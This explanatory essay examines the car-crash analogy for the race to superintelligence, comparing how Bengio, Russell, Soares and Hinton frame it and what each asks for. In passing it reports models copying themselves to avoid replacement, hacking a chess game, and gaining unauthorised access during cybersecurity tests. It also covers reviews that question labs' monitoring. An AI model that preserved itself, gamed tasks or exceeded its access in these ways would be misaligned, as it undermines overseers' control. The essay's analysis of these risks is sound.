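# The car crash analogy for the race to superintelligence

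## What is the car crash analogy, and who uses it?

The car crash analogy compares the development of advanced artificial intelligence to driving too fast toward a danger that the people aboard cannot see or choose to ignore. Researchers who want AI development slowed, redirected or halted have used it since at least 2019. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, gives the longest version, about a drive up a foggy mountain road. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has spoken of a bus and a cliff, Nate Soares of a driver asleep at the wheel, and Geoffrey Hinton of a very fast car with no steering wheel. The crash, where there is one, stands for an irreversible catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

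### The terms behind the picture

Most versions of the analogy place superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, somewhere ahead on the road. Writers often put a nearer milestone before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines about as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. There may be no particular day when a machine reaches either milestone. Bengio told the World Economic Forum's podcast in early 2026 that AI systems' intelligence is "jagged", very high on some tasks and low on others, and that it makes more sense to watch for specific skills that people, or the AI itself, could turn against society.

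A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, adds Elon Musk's xAI. People in the field call the competition to build more capable AI first "the race". The term covers states as well as companies, above all the United States and China. Bengio estimates that the leading Chinese and American companies use nearly the same technical methods, and that their systems reach roughly the same competence within six to twelve months of one another. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could probably slow the race if they agreed to. He listed the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China.

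Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Engineers cannot write that intention in directly, because they do not program a modern model's reactions one by one. They choose what it learns from and then find out how it behaves, which Bengio likens to raising a young animal. In *Introducing LawZero*, the June 2025 post that announced his non-profit safety organisation, he described experiments in which models behaved in unwelcome ways. One model, on learning that it would be replaced, copied its own code into the system where its successor would run. Another hacked the computer to win a chess game it was losing.

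Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces stronger AI, which then does the next round of research. If this cycle becomes self-sustaining, progress could speed up without anybody deciding that it should. An ordinary car has no counterpart to this, because driving it doesn't make it more powerful, and the best-known driving stories leave it out.

### How an argument from analogy works

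An argument from analogy starts with a case the audience already understands, in which certain features support a conclusion. For example, a driver in fog should slow down because she can't see far ahead, a mistake could kill her, and driving slower gives her more time to react. The speaker then supplies a mapping, which matches parts of the familiar case to parts of an unfamiliar one, and draws the same conclusion about the new case. For the inference to work, the conclusion has to depend on the features named, and the new case has to have them. Other differences don't weaken the argument. It doesn't matter that a car has a number plate and a language model doesn't, because the number plate isn't a reason to slow down in fog.

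In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell criticized the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Worrying about Mars is silly because the problem is far in the future and nobody is working to bring it about. Russell argued that distance alone is not a reason to ignore a problem. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, governments would not wait until 2068 to start working on a defence, because nobody could know beforehand how long it would take to build. The second reason does not apply to AI, since companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable systems. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival.

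The repaired version also needs checking, because it depends on hardly anyone preparing for AI research to succeed, and that has to be true of AI, however apt the joke about Mars is. Hinton guessed in April 2026 that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer, as quoted in Digital Journal's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). That is very little, though it is more than in Russell's plan for Mars, which includes no preparation at all.

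Refuting an analogy does not refute its conclusion. Ng might have been right that the worry was premature, for reasons unrelated to Mars. Likewise, a difference between AI development and driving weakens the case for slowing down only if that case depends on the two being alike in that respect. The force of an objection also depends on how much the speaker relies on the comparison. Bengio introduces his mountain road as an analogy that "has been motivating me", which is a weaker claim than calling it proof.

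### Bengio's foggy mountain road

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He says he became alarmed in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, his TED talk of 8 April 2025, Bengio (2025) recalled trying the chatbot while his grandson played with toy blocks, and realising that machines as capable as people might be only a few years away. He had expected them to take decades or centuries. In March 2023 he was a leading signatory, among some 30,000 others, of an open letter asking the labs to wait six months before building the next version, but he told the TED audience that nobody paused.

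By September 2024, Bengio was using the analogy in talks. The programme for ALL IN (2024), an AI conference in Montreal, lists him in a session on trustworthy and safe AI on 11 September. Lowey (2024) reported the talk on 16 October in *AI development is like speeding in a car on a twisty mountain*. In Lowey's account, the car is on a winding mountain road in fog, perhaps with a sharp turn ahead and a cliff beyond it, and companies and countries are pushing one another to accelerate. Bengio mentioned his children and his grandchild in the same talk, but he did not yet place them in the car.

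Bengio put passengers in the car in a TED talk, where he named his children, his grandchild and his students as the people sitting next to him and asked, "Who is beside you in the car?" A month later, his Time essay *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (Bengio, 2025) opened with the full scene. You are in a car with your loved ones, driving up a mountain range on a new road with no signposts or guardrails. Fog hides the way ahead, and the farther you go, the clearer it becomes that you might be the first people ever to drive it. There are steep slopes on either side, and if you take a curve too fast you may end up in a ditch or, at worst, go over the cliff. Later in the essay, some of the passengers, thinking of the money waiting at the destination, urge everyone to ignore the risks and "slam down the gas pedal". Bengio also wrote that the thought of what "our metaphorical car crash"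 would do to the people he loves had led him to devote the rest of his career to preventing it.

The LawZero post of June 2025 describes nearly the same road, with "an incredible prize at the top". It also says more explicitly that the car keeps speeding up because competition between companies and countries rewards those who accelerate. In the Time essay, by contrast, the pressure comes from people who want the money and dismiss the danger. Better information might cure greed or blindness, but a well-informed and decent executive facing competition will still accelerate, because otherwise a rival will. Bengio had already pointed to competition in Montreal, where he said that business leaders with good values lose out to less scrupulous ones unless governments level the playing field.

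Bengio says in Live Science's *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI* that he uses this image "a lot", so we can expect some variation. The following mapping combines the versions.

| In the car | In AI development | Does Bengio draw the link himself? |
|---|---|---|
| The new, unfamiliar mountain road | The path to AGI and beyond, which nobody has travelled | Yes |
| The fog | Missing knowledge of how advanced AI will behave and when it will arrive | Yes |
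| No signs, no guardrails | Missing technical and social safeguards | Yes |
| Steep slopes, seen through gaps in the mist | Experiments in which models deceive, cheat or protect themselves | Only by setting the two side by side |
| The ditch | A serious harm from which people could recover | No, the reader has to supply it |
| The cliff | Loss of human control over AI, at worst the end of humanity | Yes |
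| The prize at the top | Profit, and the benefits of very capable AI | Partly: he speaks of economic rewards for some |
| The loved ones | Everyone whose future is at stake, children above all | Yes |
| The people calling for more speed | Those who put the economic rewards ahead of the risks | Yes |
| The driver | Unclear | No |

As the last row shows, the versions differ on who is driving. In the LawZero post, "you" are driving. The Time essay puts you in the car but doesn't specify your seat, and in the Live Science interview all of humanity is at the wheel. The difference between Irving's ten people and all of humanity matters because a warning to slow down has to reach someone who controls the speed.

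Bengio's argument rests mostly on the fog, which represents uncertainty about the danger ahead. "There might be a precipice behind that fog," he said in Montreal, adding that science lacks the evidence to say either way. He said human-level AI could take a few years or a few decades. He concluded that when the possible harm includes the end of democracy or of humanity, even a small chance of it is enough to require that the systems people build are safe. He made the same argument at Davos in 2026, where he cited a poll in which 40% of machine-learning researchers put the probability of catastrophic outcomes at 10%. He called himself agnostic about how things will turn out and said that nobody should accept a 10% gamble on such stakes. Speed matters in the analogy because a driver in fog may not see the bend until it is too late to stop.

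The driver in the story is nervous because mountain slopes show through the fog, which alone would not justify much fear. The slopes represent the experiments in which AI models copied themselves or cheated. Bengio granted in the Time essay that these took place in controlled settings and did no great damage, but he expects far more serious results once AI systems have greater autonomy, more skill in sensitive fields, and access to things like laboratories and the internet. Someone who thinks the experiments are weak evidence about future systems will see much less danger and want a better reason to slow down.

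The host at Davos described the mountain road to Bengio and asked about the behaviour of current models. Bengio didn't discuss the road in his answer. He talked about the drive to survive, which he thinks models may pick up when developers train them to imitate people. Later, when the host asked how today's AI differs from the computers of ten years ago, Bengio compared it to a cute baby tiger that may grow into a friendly adult or a dangerous one. This comparison differs from the mountain road because a tiger has a will of its own.

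### Russell's bus

Russell co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI. In 2019, while promoting his book *Human Compatible*, he described humanity as being on a bus at least twice. He told Danny Fortson, who interviewed him for the Times of London, that the bus is going fast and "no one has any plans to stop". Asked where it was going, he said, "Off the cliff." The more hopeful line that follows in the article, about turning the bus around, is Fortson's.

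Russell (2019), in *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times*, used another bus analogy to answer sceptics within the field who saw no need to change course because they believed superintelligent machines would never arrive. He compared them to a bus driver, with all of humanity as passengers, who admits to driving as fast as he can toward a cliff but promises that "we'll run out of gas before we get there". The fuel stands for whatever AI research needs to keep succeeding. The driver is absurd because the passengers' safety depends on his failing at what he is trying to do. Russell made the same complaint in his article on the experts, where he compared AI researchers who declare superhuman AI impossible to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

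The parody shows that counting on failure is a poor plan for anyone who isn't nearly certain of it. It does not show that the fuel will last, and a driver with excellent evidence that the tank was empty would not be putting his passengers in much danger. Russell guessed in 2019 that superintelligent machines might take another 70 or 80 years, but told Fortson that his guess was probably wrong. Bengio once thought they would take decades or centuries, but by 2025 he was speaking of a few years.

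Russell's version of the analogy has no fog, unlike Bengio's. Everyone in the car, including the driver, can see the cliff, and they disagree only about whether the petrol will run out first. This is a stronger claim, so Russell has a heavier burden to show that the cliff is real. He argues that engineers build machines to achieve goals that people give them, but people cannot state their goals completely and correctly. A machine more intelligent than its makers will therefore pursue a flawed goal and anticipate attempts to interfere. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell described a point that comes before the loss of control and is harder to notice, when less time remains until that loss than it would take to solve the control problem. He said most of the people he talks to think that point has already passed.

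Russell had used a driving metaphor before the one about the bus. In *AI*, a set of lecture slides, he responded to the suggestion that developers could avoid trouble by giving AI systems no explicit goals. "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel," he wrote. The steering wheel stands for the objective that humans set for a machine.

### Soares's sleeping driver, and his plane

Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2026 podcast interview, he discussed a bus racing toward a cliff. As the host summarized it, the driver is asleep at the wheel, there is still time to wake him, and everything depends on whether he wakes. The conversation then turned to the contrast between a worried Silicon Valley and an unworried Washington, which suggests that the driver represents the government more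 than the labs.

Soares used a vehicle analogy of his own on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), where he described an airplane with no landing gear. Some engineers warn that anyone who flies in it will crash and die. The engineers building it agree that the gear is missing, but they plan to make it "on the fly", put their chance of success at 80%, and invite everybody aboard. Soares said nobody would get on.

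The two images imply quite different kinds of blame. The bus driver is asleep and does not know about the cliff, so waking the driver would save the bus. The plane's builders already know about the defect. They estimate a one-in-five chance that it will kill everyone, and they want to take off anyway. Warning them would not stop the flight, so the passengers would have to refuse to board, or somebody would have to close the runway.

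### Hinton's steering wheel

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, used a car analogy to answer one he attributed to opponents of regulation. Speaking by video link to a conference in Geneva in April 2026, he said that huge investments were going into persuading the public that regulation means slower progress. Digital Journal quoted him as saying that opponents liken unregulated AI to the accelerator and regulation to "a brake", but that they "want a very fast car with no steering wheel".

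He kept the car analogy but compared regulation to the steering wheel instead of the brake. Comparing rules to a brake implies that every rule slows progress, so a country that wants progress should have few of them. But even the keenest driver needs a steering wheel, and needs it more as the car goes faster. *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*, Okic's article for UN News, reports a fuller version: a car without a brake is in trouble on a hill, but a car without a steering wheel is in worse trouble. The article's headline still uses the brake comparison.

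An opponent could fairly answer that many rules both steer labs and slow them down. A safety test that a lab must pass before releasing a model steers the lab away from dangerous releases, but it also takes time. And on a real bend, steering works only if the car is slow enough to hold the road. Hinton's analogy is a fair reply to people who treat regulation as merely a brake, but one has to look at each rule to judge whether it steers well enough to be worth the delay. Hinton's wheel stands for control over the people who build machines, while the wheel in Russell's slides stood for the goal inside a machine.

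### Five different requests

All four men think the present course is dangerous, but their advice conflicts. Soares wants to wake the driver in order to stop the car. His interview for the Carnegie Endowment discussed whether the United States, China and the other major players could agree to a worldwide freeze on superintelligent AI.

In 2019 Russell proposed redesigning AI rather than stopping its development, although his bus analogy also seems to call for a stop. He argued that machines should start out uncertain about what people want, so that they have reason to ask permission, accept correction and allow themselves to be switched off. He thought the research could take a decade. He raised curtailing AI research, and giving up the enormous benefits he expected from it, only as one of two options in the difficult choice that would follow if the redesign failed. He has since called for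 laws too, arguing in The Trajectory's podcast interview *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI* that governments must set enforceable red lines.

Hinton asks for steering, meaning stronger governance frameworks, ethical safeguards, and much more work on safety. Slowing down is an additional request, and it underlies the pacing proposals that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in late 2026. It best fits Bengio's version of the analogy, in which the danger is taking a turn too quickly. However, the policies Bengio recommended in Montreal were transparency and liability, which would discourage recklessness without limiting speed. Companies would have to publish their safety plans, the law would protect whistleblowers, and labs that behaved unreasonably could expect lawsuits.

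Bengio's own research is on safety equipment for the car. LawZero is working on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would try to understand and predict the world without having goals of its own. He likes to think of it as "headlights and guardrails". The headlights are honest answers, including estimates of how likely a statement is to be true. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each action proposed by another AI system causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold set by humans. Neither would slow the car, and a driver with good headlights can reasonably go faster, but both have to be built and installed first. Bengio said at Davos that he believes a technical solution exists but doesn't know whether there is enough time to engineer and deploy it, which gives him a reason to want the car to go more slowly.

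## How does the analogy argue for slowing down?

Bengio's fog analogy relies on the rule, taught by driving instructors, that a driver should go slowly enough to stop within the distance she can see. She can follow the rule without knowing whether anything is in the road. The analogy therefore suits people who worry about AI but cannot say when trouble will come or what it will look like.

### The arithmetic of stopping

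Stopping distance is how far a car travels between the moment a hazard comes into view and the moment the car stands still. It has two parts. The car carries on at full speed while the driver reacts, and then it covers more ground while she brakes. The second part grows with the square of the speed:

stopping distance = reaction time × speed + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose the driver can see 50 metres into the fog, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h the car covers 21 metres before she brakes and another 14 while braking, so it stops after about 35 metres, with 15 to spare. At 100 km/h the car covers 42 metres before she brakes and would need 55 more to stop, about 97 in all. If a fallen tree appears at 50 metres, she has only 8 metres in which to brake and hits it at about 92 km/h.

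The driver of the faster car reacts as quickly and brakes as hard as the driver of the slower one. Her mistake was driving that fast before she had any evidence of a tree. The analogy is therefore an argument against waiting to deal with the dangers of AI until they become clear.

With normal reactions, the fastest safe speed in this fog is about 65 km/h. Besides slowing down, the driver could fit fog lamps. If they showed her 100 metres of road, she could just about manage 100 km/h. Quicker reactions would help less, because braking from that speed takes more than the 50 metres she can see now. If she is looking at her phone and takes three seconds to react, she hits the tree at about 31 km/h, even if she was driving at only 50 km/h.

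### Speed and sight

In AI, speed is the rate at which models gain capabilities, and visibility is how far ahead tests reveal a danger. Reaction time is how long labs and governments take to act on what they see, and braking is how quickly they can stop development.

In the analogy, distance along the road stands for progress in AI capability, so faster progress leaves less time to respond to any warning. For example, a test might reveal a dangerous ability a year before models would reach it at the usual pace. If the pace doubles, the same test gives only six months' notice, and a response that takes nine months to organise comes too late.

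The pace may have doubled. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 studying how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

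The stopping formula applies to a car that holds a steady speed until the driver brakes. If the car is still accelerating while she reacts, gaining 3 metres per second every second, the stopping distance from 50 km/h rises from 35 metres to 48, which uses up nearly all her margin. With recursive self-improvement, the lab's AI would likewise be improving faster when the lab decided to stop than when it saw the danger.

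Visibility is harder to judge, partly because most tests examine a model that a lab has already trained, so they show where the car is now. To see farther, evaluators have to extend a trend or build tasks that today's models cannot do. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but the tasks were not hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were warning that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

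METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report bears most directly on how far ahead anyone can see. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

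This is like telling the driver on the mountain road that she is safe because she hasn't reached the steep part yet. It may well be true, and it is good news about July, but the reassurance won't last long because Anthropic and its competitors are working to make their models more capable. The review is also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

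Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same problems among its limitations. Capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A sudden change would be especially problematic for anyone relying on trends, because a single new model could have capabilities beyond any that the lab's last round of tests had shown.

A lab can also pass a warning sign without being sure it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk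 was very low.

People outside the labs see even less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it wanted to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason for someone worried about a race, but it leaves legislators, who could impose a speed limit on everyone, with a worse view of the road than the companies they would be limiting. Even the people with access disagree about what the evidence shows, and METR noted that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

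### Reaction and braking

A driver who sees a tree in the road recognises the danger at once, but AI labs don't always notice a danger so quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records, which the company found only in August. These contained a fourth case, from January. A far wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Anthropic does search on a large scale, but about seven months of reaction time had passed before anyone knew about the January case.

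Governments usually take longer. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can need several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He judged policymakers' early steps in 2026 to be at least a year behind the technology. The American laws he lists are state laws, passed by California and New York in 2025 and by Illinois in early 2026. California's came about two and a half years after the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause. These transparency laws make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In the analogy, they improve visibility, and governments would need more time to pass anything that worked as a brake.

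Amodei defends some of this delay. In 2023 and 2024, he says, Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them, and a law written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Regulators therefore face the same problem as the driver in the fog, who must either steer before seeing the obstacle or wait and risk hitting it.

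Labs can move faster than legislatures when they want to. Amodei counts the delayed release of Mythos among the sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. But Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the third version of its safety policy abandoned earlier promises to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but in terms of the analogy, the passengers can no longer count on the driver to brake in time, even though she still might.

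The car analogy is slightly misleading about braking. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed because the brakes must absorb its kinetic energy. AI development has no equivalent, and a lab can switch off a training run however fast it has been progressing. Getting people to agree to stop and checking that they have takes time, while everyone else carries on. A more accurate formula for AI would multiply the pace of progress by the total time needed to notice, decide and enforce. Doubling the pace would then double the stopping distance, whereas doubling the car's speed in the fog nearly tripled it. The argument for slowing down still holds because a faster pace still means a longer stopping distance, but applying the car's square to AI would overstate the danger.

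### Krueger's case for stopping now

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who first went there to study under Bengio, takes the fog analogy further than Bengio does and wants AI development to stop immediately. He compares it to a runaway train, and concedes that there may be no cliff ahead and everything may turn out fine. But if there is a cliff, it could be anywhere, and people will not see it soon enough to stop unless they are going very slowly. If they wait until they can see the danger clearly, it may be too late.

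Krueger argues that AI progress could still bring surprises, even though researchers have found "scaling laws", steady relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance on certain measures. He says those measures don't capture what people should worry about, and the trends might not survive a change of method. For instance, AI research might suddenly produce much better learning algorithms, or AI agents might become capable enough in the physical world to start gathering energy and other resources for themselves. He is also uneasy about the focus on a few recognised dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A weak chess player facing a strong one can be confident of losing without knowing how, and her opponent has probably spotted any threat she notices.

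His account of the brakes is mostly about diplomacy. The US government would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few others, and then bring in the rest of the world. The US could pause more quickly on its own, but other countries would catch up within months or a few years, and the race would resume. He also thinks the brakes are wearing out, because AI companies are getting richer, the world is building more chips and data centres, and businesses and public services are coming to depend on AI.

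Many people who work on AI safety would rather brake later, because more advanced models would make better subjects for safety research and could help carry it out. A month's pause might therefore achieve more next year than it would now. Krueger objects that this plan works only if people know where the edge is, brake before they reach it, and keep anyone from disabling the brakes in the meantime. If each of these conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all three would be met only about half the time.

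This argument works well against a confident plan to stop at the last moment, but less well as a case for stopping today. The driver in the fog could safely travel at about 65 km/h, so the rule that she should be able to stop within the distance she can see did not require her to park. To get from that rule to a full stop, Krueger needs to show that tests reveal almost nothing in advance, or that the brakes will soon fail. METR's reviews partly support the first claim, though they describe poor visibility rather than none. The evidence on the brakes is mixed. Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's safety policy fits the idea that they are wearing out, but Amodei sees policymakers becoming more willing to act now that AI's power and risks are plain.

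### What the conclusion depends on

The driving rule supports slowing AI down only if the danger may be near, the harm can't be undone, the danger depends on speed, and the extra time would help people see what is ahead or control AI. Someone who doubts any of these conditions can accept the rule for driving and still see no reason to slow AI down.

The argument needs the cliff to be possibly near, which is a weaker claim than that it is near but a stronger one than that it could be anywhere. If the cliff is equally likely to lie at any point along a thousand kilometres of road, the chance that it lies in the next kilometre is one in a thousand, and most drivers would accept that risk for a good enough reason. But a car that keeps going will eventually reach the cliff, so the small chance is a much better reason to drive on for now than to never slow down. This is why the argument depends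 so much on forecasts, and why people who expect superintelligence within a few years are more willing to slow down than people who expect it in fifty.

Irreversibility matters because engineers normally learn from failure, and a crash that kills everyone aboard leaves nobody to improve the car. If the worst outcome were a dented bumper, it might make sense to drive on and improve the car after each collision. Bengio's point about small chances applies to a fatal crash, but the same chance of a dent would hardly justify a longer journey.

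Some hazards do not depend on speed. A car that drives over a buried mine will be destroyed even at 10 km/h. Soares's plane without landing gear looks like a hazard of this sort. Flying it more slowly will not add landing gear, but a longer flight would give its builders more time to make some. In cases like this, slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to work on the problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that work. Suppose a danger lies 120 steps of capability ahead, and a lab at full pace takes 10 steps a month. Once a test detects the danger, the lab needs two months to halt. Current tests detect it only when it is 5 steps away. Better tests would detect it at 30 steps, but they take 18 months to build.

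| Pace | Does anyone build better tests? | Danger comes into view at | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps a month | Yes, but too late to use | 5 steps | 20 steps | Crash in month 12 |
| 5 steps a month | No | 5 steps | 10 steps | Crash in month 24 |
| 5 steps a month | Yes, ready in month 18 | 30 steps | 10 steps | Stops with 20 steps to spare |
| 2.5 steps a month | No | 5 steps | 5 steps | Stops at the very edge |

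Halving the pace without building the tests only delays the crash by a year. That year has some value to the people who live through it, but it doesn't make the journey any safer. If somebody builds the tests, halving the pace prevents the crash. A lab that goes slowly enough can also stop in time without better tests, because it makes so little progress in the two months it takes to halt. But at that pace, a one-year trip takes four years. If the tests reveal nothing until the danger has arrived, the lab will crash at any pace above zero.

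METR's trouble with Mythos 5 was a small, real example of the same thing. METR needed more hard tasks ready to use to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. If new models came more slowly, there would be more time to write those tasks, provided that somebody paid people to do it.

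## Is everyone in the same car, and who is driving?

Only someone who controls the speed can decide to slow down, and few of the people at risk from advanced AI have that control. Bengio wrote in his Time essay that "we're all in the same car on a foggy mountain road." He commits himself only to the claim that everyone would suffer in a crash, though the sentence could also suggest that everyone would share the reward for arriving or has a say over the speed. In the next sentence, he writes that the economic rewards await "some at destination", and his stories never make clear who is driving.

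People who would die in the same crash don't necessarily share the reward for speed or control of the car. A taxi driver might earn a bonus for arriving early while a passenger sleeps in the back. The passenger gains nothing from the speed and can't reach the brake, but she will die too if the taxi crashes.

### The crash, the prize and the pedal

The claim that everyone would suffer is most convincing for human extinction, since neither money nor a seat on a company's board would protect anyone. It is less convincing for other catastrophes, such as a government or company using AI to seize power, because its leaders would benefit, at least for a while. Someone who fears this kind of misuse might compare herself to a pedestrian instead of a passenger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans surveyed said they were more concerned about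 people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

The rewards are easier to trace. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Most of that wealth would go to investors, founders and staff. Other benefits could reach many more people, including patients who take drugs that AI models helped discover. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes polling by Blue Rose Research in which voters saw the spread of AI as a risk to the economy and society, and concludes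 that the promise of gains trickling down has largely stopped persuading them.

Control is the most concentrated of the three. Irving guessed that fewer than ten people could slow the race if they agreed to. Governments can sometimes intervene. In June 2026, the White House used national security powers to force Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Lab employees have some influence because the companies need them, but in July more than 1,300 of them signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, which suggests they could not slow it themselves.

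### A risk that other people bear

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one who chose to take the risk. A man speeding to catch a flight will think about his own chance of dying, but he may not think about the cyclist he could kill unless his conscience or the law makes him.

AI developers would die in the crash too, but they can still take far too much risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone has 40 years left to live, and that one developer values the fortune and fame of building superintelligence first as much as four years of life, a tenth of what he has left. If the probability of a crash that kills everyone is p, he expects to gain the equivalent of 0.1 × (1 − p) of his remaining life and to lose p of it. The gamble is worth taking for him as long as p is below 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%, so he would accept a 5% risk. Across eight billion people, that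 risk amounts to an expected loss of 400 million lives.

| Whose lives count | What success is worth | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's | Four years of life to him | About 9% |
| All eight billion | Four years to him, nothing to anyone else | About 1 in 80 billion |
| All eight billion | Two weeks to each person | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All eight billion | Four years to each person | About 9% |

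If success were worth four years to everybody, a selfish developer would accept the same risk as someone who counted every life equally. The claim that developers take too much risk therefore depends on the rewards being unequal as well as on the crash being shared. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can also reasonably accept more risk than Bengio would.

These sums leave out future generations, and they average over people who would make very different choices. A woman with a terminal illness might take a 9% risk for a good chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy child might refuse a risk of one in a thousand. Even a gamble that is good on average can be wrong to impose on people who never agreed to it. Children, for example, have no way to refuse the risk that adults are taking. When he launched LawZero, Bengio wrote that "we are currently playing Russian Roulette" with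 the future of all the children.

Road law deals with the same problem by holding drivers partly responsible for the risks they impose on others. In most countries a driver must pass a test, buy insurance that will pay her victims, and answer in court if she hurts someone. A bad record raises her premium, so she pays for risky driving before she hits anybody. No US statute requires a frontier lab to hold the equivalent of a driving licence. Courts can make a lab pay for ordinary harms, but only up to what the company is worth, and after an extinction there would be no court to hear the case. Liability, which Bengio recommended in Montreal, can therefore discourage a lab from risking ordinary harms (the ditch), but it does much less to discourage it from risking extinction (the cliff).

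### Drivers who expect to share the crash

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the danger well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would act as responsibly.

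Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and was not clearly on track to find one.

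Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, so it is better evidence of what the people building AI believe than of the actual risk. The Next Web points out that many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero.

Critics suspect that warnings like these are advertising, since a product powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable, and new regulation might favour the companies that already dominate. Coxon's finances make this hard to believe of him. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He does still have a financial stake in the industry through his equity in OpenAI. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, was telling future investors that the company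 had no plan for its most serious problem, which would be more likely to put them off than to attract them.

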